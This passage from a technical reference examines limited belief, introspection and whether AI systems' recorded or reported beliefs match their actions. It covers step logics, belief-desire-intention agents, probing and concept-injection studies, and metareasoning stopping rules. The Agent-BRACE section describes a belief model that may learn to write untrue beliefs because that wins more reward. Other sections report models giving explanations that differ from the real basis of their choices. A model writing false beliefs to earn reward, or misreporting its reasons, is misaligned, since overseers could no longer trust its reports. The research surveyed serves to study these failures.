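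*Decidable Reasoning in a Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection*, by Lakemeyer and Levesque, points out that the logic of Liu and colleagues did not include beliefs about beliefs. A more recent version, in Lakemeyer and Levesque's *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (2026), gives the agent full introspection about its limited beliefs and keeps the computation tractable. So a robot can have both introspection principles and still compute its answers in reasonable time, if its designer accepts the narrower kind of belief.

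### A "no" with a counterexample

Limbo can also check whether the system considers a sentence possible at level k. It fixes the truth values of up to k facts, or of whole families of similar facts, and tries to show that the sentence is true in at least one situation.

Limbo needs to set only one fact for parcel 7, making "parcel 7 is on A" false. The first stored sentence then shortens to "parcel 7 is on B", and the other clauses about parcel 7 are already true. In the remaining clauses, no fact occurs both with and without "not", so some situation in which parcel 7 is not on A makes them all true. The robot can therefore say that "parcel 7 is on A" does not follow.

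A no based on a counterexample is correct about derivable belief, whereas a no based only on a failed search may be wrong. The test for counterexamples is kept simple so that it takes little compute, and it sometimes misses one. The robot may then have neither a derivation nor a counterexample at the level it has tried. This happens at level 0 with "parcel 7 is fragile or on B", and the robot should reply, "I have not derived it at level 0, and I have not ruled it out either."

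### Bounded answers

A bounded answer states the limit of the search, as in "I do not believe it at level 1" or "I found no derivation within 500 steps." Such an answer can be exact even if a longer search would find a derivation. If the system ran the same search and answered only "I do not believe it," that would be a guess about whether the belief can be derived.

A designer could limit the search by stopping an ordinary theorem prover after two seconds, but whether it finds a derivation in that time depends on the computer and on what else the computer is doing. Chen and colleagues recommend levels because people can understand and explain them. Anyone with a copy of the store can repeat the level-1 search and get the same result. Levels are also cumulative, so the robot believes at level 2 everything it believes at level 1. As long as the store stays the same, more effort can therefore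 change an answer only from no to yes.

Bounded answers can be more useful for reasoning than unbounded ones. Moore's example of reasoning from one's own beliefs was "If I had an older brother, I would know about it." Klassen and colleagues note that if "know" covers everything that follows from what I know, checking that I know of no brother may be very difficult. They suggest that people normally mean "it would be obvious to me". The robot could likewise have a rule that if parcel 8 were on hold, this would be obvious from its store, so the robot would believe it at level 0. If the rule is true and a level-0 search finds no hold, the robot can justifiably conclude that parcel 8 is not on hold.

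Morbini and Schubert built this kind of inference into a system called EPILOG. They define knowing a sentence through a self-query procedure that does only a little inference and always stops. If the procedure returns "unknown", EPILOG concludes that it does not know the sentence, which is correct by definition. To answer "Do pigs have wings?", it also uses a rule that if it is familiar with a kind of thing, it knows what major body parts that kind has. EPILOG is familiar with pigs, counts wings as a major body part and does not know that pigs have them, so it answers no.

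The rule's restrictions prevent unjustified conclusions. For example, people should not conclude that pigs have no appendix just because their mental picture of a pig lacks one, or that thrips have no wings when they have barely heard of thrips. In all these cases, reporting what EPILOG knows takes little computation, but the rule determines whether it can go on to draw a conclusion about the animals.

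People also seem to know in advance that some questions are not worth thinking about. When asked whether Bill Clinton is sitting down, they do not search for a proof. Morbini and Schubert suggest this is because people know that posture changes all the time, so only observation or a live report can settle the matter. They also give an exception in which a mathematician phones from an event Clinton is attending and says that Clinton is sitting if and only if 123,454,321 has a whole-number square root with a 1 among its digits. The root is 11,111, so Clinton is sitting. A robot that answered "I cannot work that out" merely because the question was about posture would be wrong. It would be safer to say, "I did not try, because questions like this usually require a look."

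### Keeping the entries simple

A designer can limit what goes into the store instead of limiting the reasoning. Lakemeyer and Lespérance do this for beliefs about other agents. Each entry in their *proper epistemic knowledge bases* is a single fact or its negation, preceded by any chain of phrases such as "the driver believes that" or "the driver considers it possible that".

Suppose the robot's store contains these two entries:

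- The night worker believes that parcel 8 is on B.
- The night worker considers it possible that the van is late.

Before taking questions, a program combines each agent's beliefs with everything that agent considers possible. The second entry becomes "the night worker considers it possible that the van is late and parcel 8 is on B". The robot can then answer questions much as a database does. It looks up both parts of "p and q", but needs to find only one part of "p or q".

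Looking up an answer takes time proportional to at most the square of the store's size, or less with an index. The preparation can take a lot of computation, because a belief may need to be copied into many possibilities, and from those into others. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the depth of the chains of belief, but not with the number of entries if the depth stays fixed. This may be acceptable, since few practical questions involve what the driver believes that the worker believes that the robot believes.

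The procedure returns either "yes" or "don't know". A "yes" is always correct. "Don't know" accurately reports that the lookup failed, but the sentence may still follow. For example, "If the night worker believes that parcel 8 is on A, he believes that it is on A or on B" is true whatever the store contains, but the lookup finds no entry that settles either half of it.

For a large class of questions, "don't know" means that the sentence does not follow from the store. Lakemeyer and Lespérance describe these as questions with no logical puzzles hidden in them. A program can make the answer complete in every case by preparing the question as well as the store, but the question may become enormously longer.

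To extend the method to introspection, programmers only have to shorten repeated phrases about the same agent, such as "the robot believes that the robot believes", before they add an entry.

The main drawback is that no entry may contain "or". The robot could not store its first sentence, "parcel 7 is on A or on B". Nor could it store the useful fact that a driver knows whether a parcel has arrived. The approach suits a list of who believes what, with uncertain locations stored separately.

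### Beliefs with a date

Another option is to count as beliefs only what the system has already concluded. Klassen and colleagues mention that Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis treated the brother example this way in 1990, equating knowing something with having concluded it. In *step logics* of this kind, the agent reasons in numbered steps, and each belief belongs to a step.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts with its four stored sentences at step 0 and is interested in whether parcel 8 is fragile. At each step, it applies its rules once to the previous step's beliefs and looks back at what those beliefs were:

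| Step | New belief about parcel 8 | New belief about the robot's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If it is on A, it is fragile. | At step 0, I did not believe that it is fragile. |
| 2 | It is fragile. | At step 1, I did not believe that it is fragile. |
| 3 | none | At step 2, I believed that it is fragile. |

All three beliefs in the last column are true and remain true. The robot only has to compare a sentence with a finite list to form each one. Its beliefs about what it had concluded by each step are exact, but it always forms them one step later. If it had left out the step number at step 2 and recorded "I do not believe that it is fragile", the record would have been false as soon as the robot made it.

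Adding times to a logic does not guarantee that it describes a real computation. In a later version that Klassen and colleagues discuss, the agent's beliefs grow as it reasons. But the agent believes every tautology from time 0, and no program could have worked them all out by then.

A system may also derive a sentence without accepting it. In Hadley's (1988) *A Process-Oriented, Intensional Model of Knowledge and Belief*, an agent can treat a new conclusion as a candidate and add it to its belief base only after checking that it is consistent with its other beliefs. The agent can also retract a belief later. Statements about belief include a time, so "the robot believed this at 10:00" and "the robot did not believe this at 10:05" can both be true. While the robot is testing a conclusion, it should report that it has derived the conclusion but does not believe it.

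### Answers that go stale

Computing an answer can change the system's stored beliefs. Rohit Parikh's definition of a knowledge algorithm, which Klassen and colleagues consider adding to their logic, allows for this. Such an algorithm consists of a database and a procedure that works on a question up to some limit, then returns an answer or "I don't know". The procedure may update the database as it works. A series of well-chosen questions could therefore lead the system to a conclusion it would not have reached within the limit if asked about it directly.

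If the warehouse robot saves each conclusion it reaches, its answers about limited belief can become outdated even without new information from anyone. Suppose a worker asks whether it believes at level 0 that parcel 7 is fragile or on B, and it correctly says no. Another worker then asks the same question at level 1. The robot makes its case split, answers yes and saves the sentence. If the first worker repeats the level 0 question, the answer is now yes. Limbo did something similar in the Sudoku test, where each number it worked out went into the knowledge base and could make the next cell easier.

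Saving a derived conclusion does not make answers about derivable belief out of date, because adding a consequence of the store leaves the set of consequences unchanged. This holds only if the conclusion follows from the stored sentences. If the robot concludes "Parcel 8 may ship" because it does not believe there is a hold, the conclusion does not follow from them. The robot then has to save that reason with the conclusion and remove both when a clerk enters a hold.

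*Introspection as an Action in Relational Models* (Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada, 2019) treats introspection as an action that changes what an agent knows. It starts with agents who lack introspection and defines operations that supply it. These operations can have side effects, and the paper examines, among other questions, whether an agent keeps its original knowledge about the world.

A robot can believe something without believing that it believes it. Suppose a robot considers only one situation, U, possible, and that parcel 8 is on shelf A in U. The robot then believes that the parcel is on A. Suppose also that if U were the real situation, the robot would consider only another situation, V, possible, and that the parcel is on shelf B in V. Then in U, the robot does not believe that the parcel is on A. Since U is the only situation the robot considers possible, it does not believe that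 it believes the parcel is on A.

The operation for positive introspection adds shortcuts. If the robot considers U possible, and would consider V possible in U, the operation makes it consider V possible too. The robot now considers both U and V possible, and no longer believes that parcel 8 is on A. It satisfies positive introspection for that sentence only because it has lost the belief it was supposed to become aware of.

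A program that reads the store from outside avoids this side effect because it can work on a frozen copy and keep its intermediate conclusions in separate memory. Its answer can include the time the copy was made.

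## Whether the recorded beliefs are the ones the system acts on

A program that works on a frozen copy of the warehouse robot's belief store can report its contents exactly and still mislead a worker about what the robot will do. The gripper uses its own table of weights, so it clamps parcel 8 hard whatever the store implies. The worker can predict the robot's behaviour from the report only where the store controls that behaviour.

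### Agents that act from their store

In one classical design, the store controls behaviour because the programmers wrote the agent that way. A *belief-desire-intention agent* keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it would like to achieve and what it has decided to do. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle that it runs through:

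1. Sensors deliver new information about the surroundings.
2. A belief revision function compares this information with the stored beliefs, deals with conflicts and updates the store.
3. From its beliefs and current intentions, the agent generates goals it might pursue.
4. A filter drops the goals that are unrealistic given the beliefs. The goals that remain become intentions.
5. Each intention selects a plan, usually one that a programmer wrote in advance, and the agent carries it out.

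Information from the sensors reaches the motors only through the store. Suppose the robot's only plan for parcels it believes to be fragile is "to lift a parcel I believe to be fragile, use the soft grip". Anyone who reads the program can then verify that believing Fragile(8) leads to the soft grip. But the plan has to test for the same kind of belief as the self-query. If it tests only for stored sentences, the robot will not use the soft grip on parcel 8, because it can derive Fragile(8) but has not stored it.

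If even one line of code moves a motor without consulting the belief store, that movement doesn't depend on the system's recorded beliefs. The gripper's weight table is an example. But a programmer can find such a line by reading the code.

Learned components are harder to check. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that add machine learning to belief-desire-intention agents, or to agents whose parts fit the same scheme. Of these papers, 50 use large language models. The survey lists 46 works on representing beliefs but only 7 on revising them, and most of those 7 turn sensor output into beliefs without resolving conflicts.

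Where the learned component sits in the cycle matters for self-reports. In one of the surveyed systems, a neural network interprets the surroundings, and its output becomes a belief that helps determine which plan the agent selects. The network may store false beliefs, but the agent still acts on what is stored. In other systems, the beliefs are only implicit in the parameters of a language model. Users have to prompt the model to find out what it believes, and they have no record to check its answer against.

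### Beliefs that a language model writes

Language models can also write the store, read it and choose the action. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between two models that play text adventures together. After each step, the *belief model* writes an updated list of beliefs based on the goal, the previous list and the new observation. The *policy model* then chooses an action based on the goal, the updated list and the same observation. It does not see the earlier history of the game, so it depends on the list for anything it can no longer observe.

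Each entry is one claim in plain English with one of seven labels:

| Label | Grounds for using it |
|---|---|
| confirmed | The agent observed it this turn. |
| almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since. |
| probable | It follows from the goal or from a strong pattern. |
| possible | The agent has not been there, but the context gives some reason to expect it. |
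| unlikely | The agent has visited nearby rooms and found no support for it. |
| doubtful | There is evidence against it. |
| unknown | There is no evidence. |

The belief model must upgrade an entry to "confirmed" if a new observation confirms it, and replace the entry at once if an observation contradicts it. The list must cover the agent's location, the known exits, the objects that matter for the goal, the inventory and the progress so far. It must not contain plans or recommendations, because the policy model chooses the actions. A warehouse robot built this way might write, "It is almost certain that parcel 8 is on shelf A." A worker could tell from the label that the robot had seen the parcel there earlier but was not looking at it now.

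During training, a larger language model judged whether each update included the new facts and dropped outdated ones, and whether the claims and their labels matched the true state of the game. The belief model earned rewards for meeting these criteria, for using a variety of labels and for the policy model's success. Singh and colleagues tested the design on small models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of games won, averaged over three kinds of game.

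| Design | 3 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Belief model left untrained while the policy model learns | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| An untrained model's summary in place of the labelled claims | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| No list; the agent sees the whole history | 58.3 | 74.0 |

Worse lists led to fewer wins, so the policy model must be using the list for something. But these comparisons replace or degrade the whole list, so they do not show whether changing a single entry would change the agent's next action. The policy model also sees the current observation and could act on that alone.

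Training also creates a risk that the belief model will learn to write whatever makes the policy model act well, whether or not it is true, because it earns a reward when the policy model wins. The rewards for accuracy are meant to prevent this. When Singh and colleagues removed the two rewards that depended on the judge, the larger agent's average score fell from 79.3 to 75.3 per cent, but its score in the cooking game rose from 69.0 to 82.0 per cent. This is a single result, but it suggests that the most accurate beliefs are not always the most useful for winning.

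Singh and colleagues also checked whether the labels were well calibrated. They converted each label into a probability, from 1 for "confirmed" down to 0 for "unknown", and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, although they describe the result as well below this chance level.

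The scoring method is partly responsible. "Unknown" means that the agent has no evidence, but the conversion treats it as certainty that the claim is false, which confuses not believing p with believing not-p. Early on, 68 per cent of the claims labelled "unknown" were true, and each of them counted as the largest possible error. The labels at the top of the scale did much better. At least 95 per cent of "confirmed" claims and 91 per cent of "almost certain" claims were true. These figures rely on the same judge that supplied the training rewards.

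### Walking into a wall it had reported

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the open language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step. In three of the failures they examined, it chose to walk into a wall, even though it correctly answered that there was a wall in that direction when they asked it separately about the same map.

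A belief store containing those answers would have been accurate, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict the next move. The three failures were selected, so they cannot show how often this happens. The model also answered the questions in a separate run, where it may have worked out something it had not considered when it chose the move.

Okcu and colleagues therefore tried to measure the gap over 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs with *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes estimated where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate what the model wanted, they looked for a value for each situation that would best explain its choices. The *belief-action gap* of an action a is then

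R = max E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)].

V(a) is the value of the situation that the action leads to. E is the average over the situations the model might be in, weighted by the probes' probabilities, and the maximum is over all available actions a′. Suppose probes in the warehouse robot gave 0.8 to "parcel 7 is on A" and 0.2 to "it is on B", and that reaching the right shelf was worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Driving to A would have an expected value of 0.8 and driving to B 0.2. The gap would be 0.6 if the robot drove to B and zero if it drove to A, even if the parcel turned out to be on B.

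The average gap between the model's actions and its probed beliefs was 0.467 when the experimenters made the model answer without reasoning, and 0.268 after it reasoned. The gap narrowed even though the probed beliefs became vaguer. In situations absent from the probes' training, the probes' best guess of the model's position was right 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after.

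The size of the gap depends on both estimates, and neither is very accurate. The estimated values predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may come from errors in the estimated values. Probe errors cannot explain all of it, because the gap was about as large (0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after) in the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right.

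Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the model later stated its choice in the text, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) after its preference had settled. During that stretch, a record copied from the text would not yet have included the choice.

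Changes of preference also had little to do with corrected beliefs. In the decisions with reports, the model's preferred direction changed 682 times, but at least one of six reports about the surroundings switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. The reports still contained some information about what the model would do, because adding them to a statistical forecast helped it predict when a good choice was about to turn into a bad one.

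### Changing a belief to see whether behaviour follows

A designer can test whether a recorded belief affects the system's actions by editing the store. The warehouse robot could lift parcel 8 many times from the same starting position, half the time with "parcel 8 is fragile" in its store and half the time with "parcel 8 is sturdy". If the grip is the same either way, the entry does not control it. A language model's choices vary from run to run, so the designer also needs a comparison in which the entry's wording changes but its meaning stays the same.

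The edited belief should concern something the robot cannot currently perceive. If the camera shows a "fragile" sticker, it is sensible for the robot to ignore the entry "parcel 8 is sturdy". Agent-BRACE's rules require the belief model to replace an entry that conflicts with what the agent observes.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a successful test of this kind on a small network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody had told the network the rules or shown it a board. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations and flipped a piece there. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

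In the grid world, editing the text of the model's reasoning changed its choice much more often than editing its activations. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice of direction was correct. The model switched to that direction every time if it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7 at that point, and in 62.5 per cent of cases if the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6 per cent of cases. Pushing the activations towards a particular action produced that action 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a push in a random direction.

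This is encouraging for designs with a written store, because it shows that text can steer such a model. But the added sentence was an instruction. An entry like "there is a wall to the left" only describes the situation, so the model has to infer what to do from it, and in the three wall cases it failed to act on that kind of information.

An entry may also have to compete with what the model learned in training. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models false statements, such as "The capital of France is New York", and asked about the same fact. To see which answer was stronger inside the model, they copied its internal state at many points into a separate run, had the model describe it and counted how often each answer appeared. They subtracted the false answer's share from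 the true answer's share, so a positive score means the true answer appeared more often.

| What the model read before the question | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false statement | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false statement, with an instruction to treat the user's input as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The same instruction worked in Gemma but not in Llama, which gave the false answer in only 39 per cent of cases where the two answers were in little internal conflict and 53 per cent where the conflict was strong. So writing "treat the belief store as authoritative" at the top of a prompt may not be enough to make a model act on the store. A model should be more likely to use the recorded location of parcel 7, because no training text mentions it. But the robot's fourth sentence implies that a sack of gravel on shelf A is fragile, and a language model that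 reads the store might well still handle the sack as gravel.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the internal representation of whichever answer the model had not chosen. The balance between the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A shift counted even if it was too small to change the answer. In a further test, the intervention changed final answers while the written reasoning stayed exactly the same, so the text alone does not determine the model's answer.

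If the designer edits an entry and the robot's behaviour changes to match, the entry can influence behaviour in the situations the designer tried, though something else may override it in others. If the behaviour does not change to match, the robot may have the same information elsewhere, such as in a map inside its navigation software.

### Comparing reports with choices

When nobody can edit the beliefs, a designer can still ask the system about them and check the answers against what it does. For example, the robot could answer "Do you believe this parcel is fragile?" for a few hundred parcels and then lift each one.

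Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared the preferences a language model reported with the ones it acted on. They trained the model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, for example which of two washing machines Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had weights for five features, such as price and noise, but the training examples contained only choices. They then worked out from the model's choices which weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. A correlation of 1 between the stated weights and those it used would be perfect agreement.

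| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the choices, compared with the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Stated weights, compared with the weights behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The two versions would have looked fairly similar in tests of their choices alone, but only the later one could describe how it chose. It gained this ability without any training in self-report. Related models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but the weights they stated tended to run opposite to the ones they used.

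van Duijn and colleagues give another example of reports that fail this comparison. In an experiment from 2023, the correct answer to every multiple-choice example in the prompt was in the first position. The models picked up the pattern and followed it, but when asked to explain their answers, they generally gave other reasons.

Even perfect agreement would not prove that a report and a choice have the same source. Suppose the warehouse has so far handled only light glass and heavy tools. The robot grips the glass gently because its table lists a low weight, and it reports that the glass is fragile because its store implies it. The report and the grip agree until a heavy glass tabletop arrives, which the robot reports is fragile but does not grip gently.

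Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the model for a common source of its choices and its reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character, so that both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The two groups overlap, so the method can distinguish them on average but can't establish whether a particular model reports accurately. It also needs more work before it can be used on beliefs that are less simple than five weights.

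Disagreement between a system's reported beliefs and its behavior is not conclusive either, since a robot that crushes a parcel it reports as fragile may have orders to crush it for recycling.

### Planting a thought

An experimenter can test whether a report depends on an inner state by changing the state while keeping the question the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. For a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the difference, which served as a representation of the concept, to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model responded coherently, said yes before mentioning the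 concept, and named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the most favourable settings. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Its reports of injected thoughts were therefore fairly trustworthy, but a denial was very weak evidence that nothing had been injected. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

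Lindsey also asked the model unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and the injections did not produce more yes answers. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that injection makes the model say yes to anything. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may well do better or worse.

Lindsey counts a model's self-description as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The description must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not infer the state by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state internally as its own, instead of just producing a word that happens to be active. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

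A system with a written store of beliefs would fail the condition that rules out reading its own output. This is acceptable because the system is supposed to look up its beliefs in the record, where users can look them up too.

The models also seem to draw on earlier internal states when reporting what they meant to say. When Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted a representation of "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model said the word was intended. The answer therefore depended on an internal state, but one that Lindsey had planted.

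Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models for a more exact report. They showed a model 30 questions, each labelled according to whether a particular answer was weakly, moderately or strongly present in its internal state, and then had it predict the label for new questions. Gemma and Llama were right in 42 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When the experimenters planted the false answer in Gemma's activations, without changing the text of the question, the share of predictions that it was strongly present rose from 17 to 47 per cent. The models evidently have some information about these states, but their reports barely distinguish three levels and so are much less precise than those of a program that prints a stored probability to the last digit.

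### Does the system know itself better than an outsider?

A model might predict its own behaviour correctly just by knowing how models like it usually behave. To rule this out, researchers compare its self-reports with the predictions of an outsider who has the same data about its behaviour. If the model does better, it may have *privileged access*, a source of information about itself that others lack.

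In a 2025 study, Felix Binder and colleagues found evidence for privileged access. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Binder's team trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did.

Siyuan Song and colleagues found the opposite the same year. They asked models to judge, for instance, whether sentences were grammatical, and compared these judgments with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Song's group attributed most of the apparent advantage of self-report to similarity between models, because a model's judgments also fit the probabilities of closely related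 models well. In a second paper, Song and others argued that introspection requires a system to know its own state better than an outsider could, and that a causal link between the state and the report is not enough.

The two findings are compatible because a model could have privileged access to its behaviour but not to its judgments about language, or the reverse. Binder's group trained the model to predict behaviour and tested those predictions, while Song's group tested judgments about language. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues add some support for Binder's side. Where Gemma's and Llama's internal states differed, each model predicted the strength of its own beliefs better than the strength of the other's. I agree with van Duijn and colleagues that the evidence is mixed, and that any such access is narrow and unreliable.

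The outsider in these experiments may also be a poor predictor. Binder's second model had records of the first one's behaviour, but a better method might have predicted that behaviour more accurately from the same records. More accurate self-reports therefore show an advantage only over the outsider tested. The model may still have access to its own states even if the outsider is equally accurate, since the outsider may have reached the same answers in a different way.

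The designer of an explicit belief system does not need the robot to have privileged access to its beliefs, because a worker could not check a report containing information that nobody could get from the store. It is more useful to find out whether the store helps an outsider predict the robot's actions. The designer can train one program to predict them from the camera images and the task, and another from the same data plus the store. If the second program predicts no better on new parcels, the robot may be acting on something else, or the store may only repeat what the images already show.

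If the store improves the predictions, it contains information about what the robot will do. But it would also contain that information if a language model chose each action first and then wrote down beliefs to match. To rule that out, the designer has to change an entry before the robot acts and watch what the gripper does.

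## Handling a question from start to finish: a worked design

A designer who has chosen a language, a sense of "belief" and a way to limit searches still has to turn a worker's question into an answer the worker can use. The procedure below is this reference's own combination of parts from the work described so far, and nobody has tested it. Its closest working precedent is EPILOG, in which Morbini and Schubert built a fast self-query that returns yes if the system knows a sentence and no otherwise. If it returns no for both a sentence and its negation, the answer to the user's question is "unknown".

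When a question arrives, a program outside the belief store freezes a copy of the store and notes the time. It then takes five steps:

1. Settle which sense of "believe" the worker means: stored, derivable or acted on. If the wording leaves this open, assume derivable belief and make that clear in the answer.
2. Check whether the question refers to itself. If it falls outside the class of sentences that the belief axioms safely cover, skip the search and answer "undetermined".
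3. Choose a method. A lookup settles stored belief. For derivable belief, search for a derivation and for a counterexample side by side. Neither method reveals the belief acted on, which takes tests of behaviour.
4. Set a budget for the search.
5. Answer with the sense, the status, the time of the snapshot and the precision.

Step 3 takes more care when a worker asks about the world and the store has no answer. Suppose someone asks whether the dock bell rang this morning. EPILOG can answer a similar question about a telephone. It uses four premises to conclude that the phone did not ring: it was within earshot the whole time, it was conscious, its hearing was normal, and under those conditions it would know about any ringing. The warehouse program should answer no only if the store contains such premises, and it should state them: "No. My microphone was on all morning and picked up no bell."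 Without them, it can only say, "I have no record of the bell."

### What an answer contains

When a worker asks, "Do you believe that parcel 8 is fragile?", the program might log "derivable belief; yes; 10:00; exact" and answer, "Yes. At 10:00 this followed from my records." A technician can check the log entry, which the worker never has to see. In *Metareasoning as an Integral Part of Commonsense and Autocognitive Reasoning*, Morbini and Schubert want a self-aware agent both to be open about how it represents and uses its knowledge and to show its self-awareness in ordinary conversation.

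The status takes one of four values:

| Status | What the program has found |
|---|---|
| yes | The sentence is in the store, or the program has a derivation of it. |
| no | The sentence is not in the store (for stored belief), or it is false in some situation that fits the store (for derivable belief). |
| undetermined | The store settles neither yes nor no, and a longer search would not change that. |
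| not found within the budget | The search ended with neither a derivation nor a counterexample. |

The robot answers "no" to "Do you believe that parcel 7 is on shelf A?" because it cannot derive that the parcel is there. The question "Is parcel 7 on shelf A?" is about the shelf, and that question has the status "undetermined".

Theorem provers already use labels like these. TPTP, a library of test problems for them, publishes a standard list, and its *SZS Ontology* recommends a short selection for everyday use. "Theorem" corresponds to the yes above and "CounterSatisfiable" to the no. Sutcliffe (2008), in *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software*, separates labels for what a prover has established from labels for why it has established nothing. The slides in TPTP's *The SZS No-Success Ontology* distinguish "no success" from failure. "Timeout" means that the prover reached its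 time limit, and "GaveUp" means that it stopped because its method is incomplete. A worker should be told which one happened, since more time may help after a timeout but not after the program has run out of things to try.

The list also has a label for contradictory axioms. The warehouse program needs one too, because it would answer yes to every question if its store were contradictory.

How precise an answer can be depends on how the program found it. Lookups, derivations and counterexamples give exact answers. After an unsuccessful search, the program should report how far it searched and how often such searches miss something, if anyone has measured that.

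### How long to search

A program can answer many questions so quickly that its time budget hardly matters. When Vezina and Esfandiari tested their agent language on a contest map with 2,500 possible locations, a query took 16 milliseconds, and the agent had four seconds to choose each action. Building the list of possible situations took 14 seconds, so the agent might miss its first three moves. A warehouse program should do this preparation before the shift starts.

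For harder questions, the program needs a rule for when to stop computing. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed one in the theory of *rational metareasoning*, which treats each computation as an action with a possible benefit and a penalty for the resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*: the expected improvement in the decision from a computation and the best computations to follow it, minus the penalty for carrying them out. The program should continue while this value is positive. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this idea to choose which moves an Othello program should examine. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, while examining far fewer positions.

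Suppose a worker asks the robot whether its measurements imply that tonight's load fits into one van. The robot's quick packing program answers such questions wrongly 10 per cent of the time, because it can miss an arrangement that works. A wrong answer costs 100 euros, the price of an unneeded second van. Each further round of searching costs 2 euros in waiting time and halves the error rate.

| Rounds | Error | Expected loss from error | Gain from the latest round | Cost of searching | Total |
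|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | €10.00 | | €0 | €10.00 |
| 1 | 5% | €5.00 | €5.00 | €2 | €7.00 |
| 2 | 2.5% | €2.50 | €2.50 | €4 | €6.50 |
| 3 | 1.25% | €1.25 | €1.25 | €6 | €7.25 |

The first two rounds each gain more than the 2 euros they cost. The third would gain only 1.25 euros, so the program stops after two.

A round gains 100 euros times half the current error, which is more than 2 euros whenever the error is above 4 per cent. The program can therefore just compare the error with that threshold. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, proved that when language models revise their own answers, one fixed quality threshold is likewise optimal in every round, provided improvements shrink as answers get better. They had three models improve computer code, and most of the progress came in the first three or four rounds. Computing a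 good threshold took seconds, and on 50 new problems, stopping at that threshold did better than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

The program should stop sooner if the driver is in a hurry. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out the best stopping time for answers whose quality rises as 1 − e^(−kt), quickly at first and then more slowly. If each second of delay lowers the answer's value by c, the best time to stop is ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should stop after 9.16 seconds. Doubling c cuts this to 2.23 seconds.

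In the van example, the program looks only one round ahead. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that whenever a program that looks one round ahead would run another computation, the best possible policy would also continue. But such a program tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. This does no harm in the van example, because each round gains less than the one before.

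It can do harm in reasoning by cases. If a sentence follows from the store only after two case splits, the first split alone yields nothing, and a program that looks one split ahead may never try the second. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, point out that algorithms often have a set-up phase that brings no improvement. Their example is a newspaper company that uses the night to plan delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third.

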